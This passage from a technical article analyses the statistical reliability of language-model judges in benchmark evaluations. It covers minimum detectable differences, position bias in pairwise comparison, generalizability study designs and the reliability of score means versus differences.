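At each benchmark's usual number of items, the minimum detectable difference (MDD) for one judge ranged from 0.41 points on AlpacaEval 2 to 1.24 on the screened set. The screened set has the largest MDD partly because its scores are more spread out. It still separates systems better than MT-Bench does, because the systems' means covered 2.63 points on the screened set and only 1.09 on MT-Bench.

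Anand then collected 60 improvements from published papers and converted them to the same 0-to-5 scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points, below all four measured MDDs. The 17 improvements on MT-Bench had a median of 0.17, and all were below that benchmark's MDD of 0.54.

These floors come from the nine-judge panel and are probably too high for current judges. If the variance between systems on MT-Bench stayed the same, the published ceilings would imply that, with unlimited items, the floor is about 0.47 points for the nine judges and 0.29 for the six. The median MT-Bench improvement would still be below the lower of these. The floor may also be lower when a paper compares a new method with a baseline built on the same model, because a judge that favors the model's style would favor both. Scores alone don't establish an improvement smaller than the MDD, though it may be real.

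The rubric also matters. Anand rescored the same MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own prompt, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers. The ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. But the MDD fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the 0-to-5 scale, so the change mainly spread the systems' scores further apart.

Few papers give readers enough information to check a result in this way. Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026, found 628 and had a language model code a random sample of 320. Of these, 227 compared systems using a judge:

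| Information | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Names the judge model | 91% |
| Gives the number of items | 70% |
| Reports any measure of uncertainty | 46% |
| Specifies the judge's version | 39% |
| States whether the evaluation was repeated | 20% |
| Controls the order of answers | 16% |

A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers agreed with 88% of its codings.

### What pairwise comparison gains and costs

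Anand also tested judges that choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Four judges compared answers from twelve systems with those from the same baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 tasks, judging each pair in both orders. They agreed much more closely about which systems were better, and the ceiling for a single judge rose to 0.986. The test was small, and the 95% interval runs from 0.934 to 1. Even the lower end is above every ceiling for scored answers, though only just above the 0.929 that the six current judges reached on the screened set.

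Comparing answers in pairs introduces position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so putting every system in the same position doesn't fully cancel the bias. Showing each pair in both orders balances the effect but doubles the number of calls. The median of 53 published improvements in win rate was 7.0 points, which is smaller than the 8.6-point bias.

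Small improvements can be undetectable even when the ceiling is near 1. The ceiling is high here because the systems differed so much, with win rates from 10% to 87%. With both orders and one judge, the MDD was 10.1 points for 500 items and 9.8 for 805, and 37 of the 53 published improvements were smaller than that. Anand attributes the large MDD to the limited number of items, but the measured system-by-judge variance of 0.0011 implies that with one judge it would be at least 9.2 points even with unlimited items. Using two judges reduces the MDD to between 7 and 8 points.

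Win rates show how often a system beats the baseline, but unlike scores, they don't show by how much or whether either answer is good.

### Choosing the number of prompts, models and runs

An evaluator can estimate the variances in a small pilot and use them to plan the full evaluation. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with simulated ratings of 120 requests that learners of English wrote to a professor. Three models rate each request from 0 to 5, five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric, for 7,200 ratings in all. The aim is to tell requests apart, so requests replace systems in the formula.

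1. Kishore first checks only the repeated runs. Krippendorff's alpha is between 0.91 and 0.94 for every combination of prompt and model, which looks excellent.
2. The next step is to estimate the variances. Real differences between requests contribute 1.089. Prompts that change the order of the requests contribute 0.052, models that do so contribute 0.154, and combinations of prompt and model contribute 0.072. Runs and unexplained error contribute 0.108.
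3. Each variance is then divided by the number of conditions it averages over. For two prompts, two models and one run, the error is 0.052/2 + 0.154/2 + 0.072/4 + 0.108/4, or 0.148. The coefficient is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.148), or 0.88.
4. After repeating the calculation for other designs, the evaluator picks the cheapest one that is precise enough.

| Prompts | Models | Runs | Calls per request | Coefficient |
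|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Four calls spread over two prompts and two models do better than five runs of one prompt on one model. If the evaluator wants to generalize only to these three models, the coefficient for four prompts, three models and one run rises from 0.93 to 0.98, because the models' particular preferences no longer count as error.

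Kishore chose the variances, so the table illustrates the method and isn't evidence about real models. Measurements from real judges show a similar pattern. On a safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, with nine times as many calls. Increasing to five prompts and eight runs would cut it by only another 5%, with 120 times the original number of calls. On MT-Bench, Anand's best split of 120 calls per system was 30 items, four judges and one run. With 1,080 calls, it was 108 items, ten judges and still one run.

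A system's answers also vary when it repeats a task, but this seems to matter less than the choice of judge. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimated the variances for five systems on MT-Bench and found that differences between judges contributed 0.34 to 0.95, while differences between repeated answers contributed at most 0.27.

A small pilot can give very imprecise estimates. Kishore's 95% interval for the variance in severity between models is wide, from 0.02 to 4.14, because it is based on only three models.

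Any bias that all the judges share also counts as real quality in the formula, so adding judges doesn't remove it. Kishore built such a bias into the simulated models, which gave longer requests higher scores than human raters did, by 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. None of the reliability or agreement measures revealed it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judge models overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as two independent votes.

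Precision can improve much faster than accuracy. On a set of news summaries, Anand increased the number of items from 10 to 50 and the number of judges from one to nine. The generalizability coefficient rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but Kendall's tau between the judges' and experts' rankings of the systems rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

### Why a mean is more reliable than a difference

The same reasoning applies to the scores within a profile. Suppose novelty and clarity scores each have a variance of 1 across items and a reliability of 0.70, so 0.30 of each variance is error. Suppose also that the two scores correlate at 0.50 and their errors are independent.

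| | Sum of the two scores | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.50 = 3 | 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.50 = 1 |
| Error variance | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Reliability | 1 − 0.60/3 = 0.80 | 1 − 0.60/1 = 0.40 |

The mean is half the sum, so its reliability is also 0.80. Adding and subtracting the scores produce the same amount of error, but subtracting removes most of what the dimensions have in common. For two equally variable dimensions with reliability $\rho$ and correlation $c$, the general formulas are

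$$\rho_{\text{mean}}=\frac{\rho+c}{1+c},\qquad \rho_{\text{difference}}=\frac{\rho-c}{1-c}$$

The best statistical argument for reporting a mean is that it is more reliable than the separate scores it combines. This is also true of longer questionnaires. In *A Generalizability Analysis of the Mobile Phone Addiction Tendency Scale*, the overall score had a reliability coefficient of 0.91, while its four dimensions had coefficients between 0.6 and 0.8.

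The low reliability of differences limits what a single item's profile can show. In the example, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.77 points, so the gap between a proposal's novelty and clarity scores would have to differ from the average gap by about 1.5 points before error became an unlikely explanation. A proposal that scores 4 for novelty and 3 for clarity may not be unusually strong on novelty.

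Sometimes the total score predicts the true score on a dimension better than that dimension's own score does. Meijer, Boevé and colleagues (2017), in *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education*, tested this on two university exams. In one, the scores for factual knowledge and conceptual understanding had reliabilities of 0.52 and 0.58. The total score accounted for 80% of the variance in the true score on each part, so the separate scores added nothing useful. The result was the same for the second exam.

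In the novelty and clarity example, each dimension's own score accounts for 70% of the variance in its true score, and the mean of the two accounts for 69%. The mean would predict better if the correlation between the two scores were above 0.52. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, judges' scores on different dimensions correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, so separate scores may often add little for a typical text.

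However, this test measures average accuracy across all items. A mean can predict novelty well for most proposals and still be far off for one that is highly original but impossible to carry out. The mean also loses its advantage when the dimensions are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0, the mean and the difference both have a reliability of 0.70, and at −0.30 the mean's reliability falls to 0.57 while the difference's rises to 0.77. In Si and colleagues' 2024 ratings, novelty and feasibility correlated at −0.073, so averaging the two scores adds almost nothing to reliability.

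Halo, the effect of a judge's general impression on separate scores, also changes the calculation. *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (Williams and Zimmerman, 1996) points out that the usual formula assumes independent errors and underestimates the reliability of a difference when the errors are positively correlated. If halo makes the errors in the example correlate at 0.50, the error variance of the sum rises to 0.90 and that of the difference falls to 0.30, so both have a reliability of 0.70. Halo makes dimensions correlate more strongly, which can make their mean look more reliable than it is.

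Comparisons between systems are less noisy than comparisons between single items, because each system's profile averages over many texts. In Yu and Qiu's benchmark, InciteResearch led the plain prompt by 0.58 points on novelty and 0.59 on impact but trailed by 0.35 on feasibility. Nobody has measured $V_{sj}$ for that benchmark. If it were 0.04 on each dimension, the floor with two judges would be 0.39 points per dimension, before counting any error from the items. Of the three differences, only those on novelty and impact would exceed that floor.

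InciteResearch leads by 0.27 points in the three-dimension mean. If each judge's biases were independent across dimensions, the floor for that mean would be 0.23, and the lead would just exceed it. If each judge favored a system equally on all three dimensions, the floor would stay at 0.39, and the lead would not count. The gap between InciteResearch's novelty lead and its feasibility deficit is 0.93 points. The floor for that contrast is 0.55 if the biases are independent and lower if they are shared, so the gap exceeds it in both cases. The separate scores support a firmer conclusion than the mean here, because averaging reduces the error but also cancels part of the difference between the systems.
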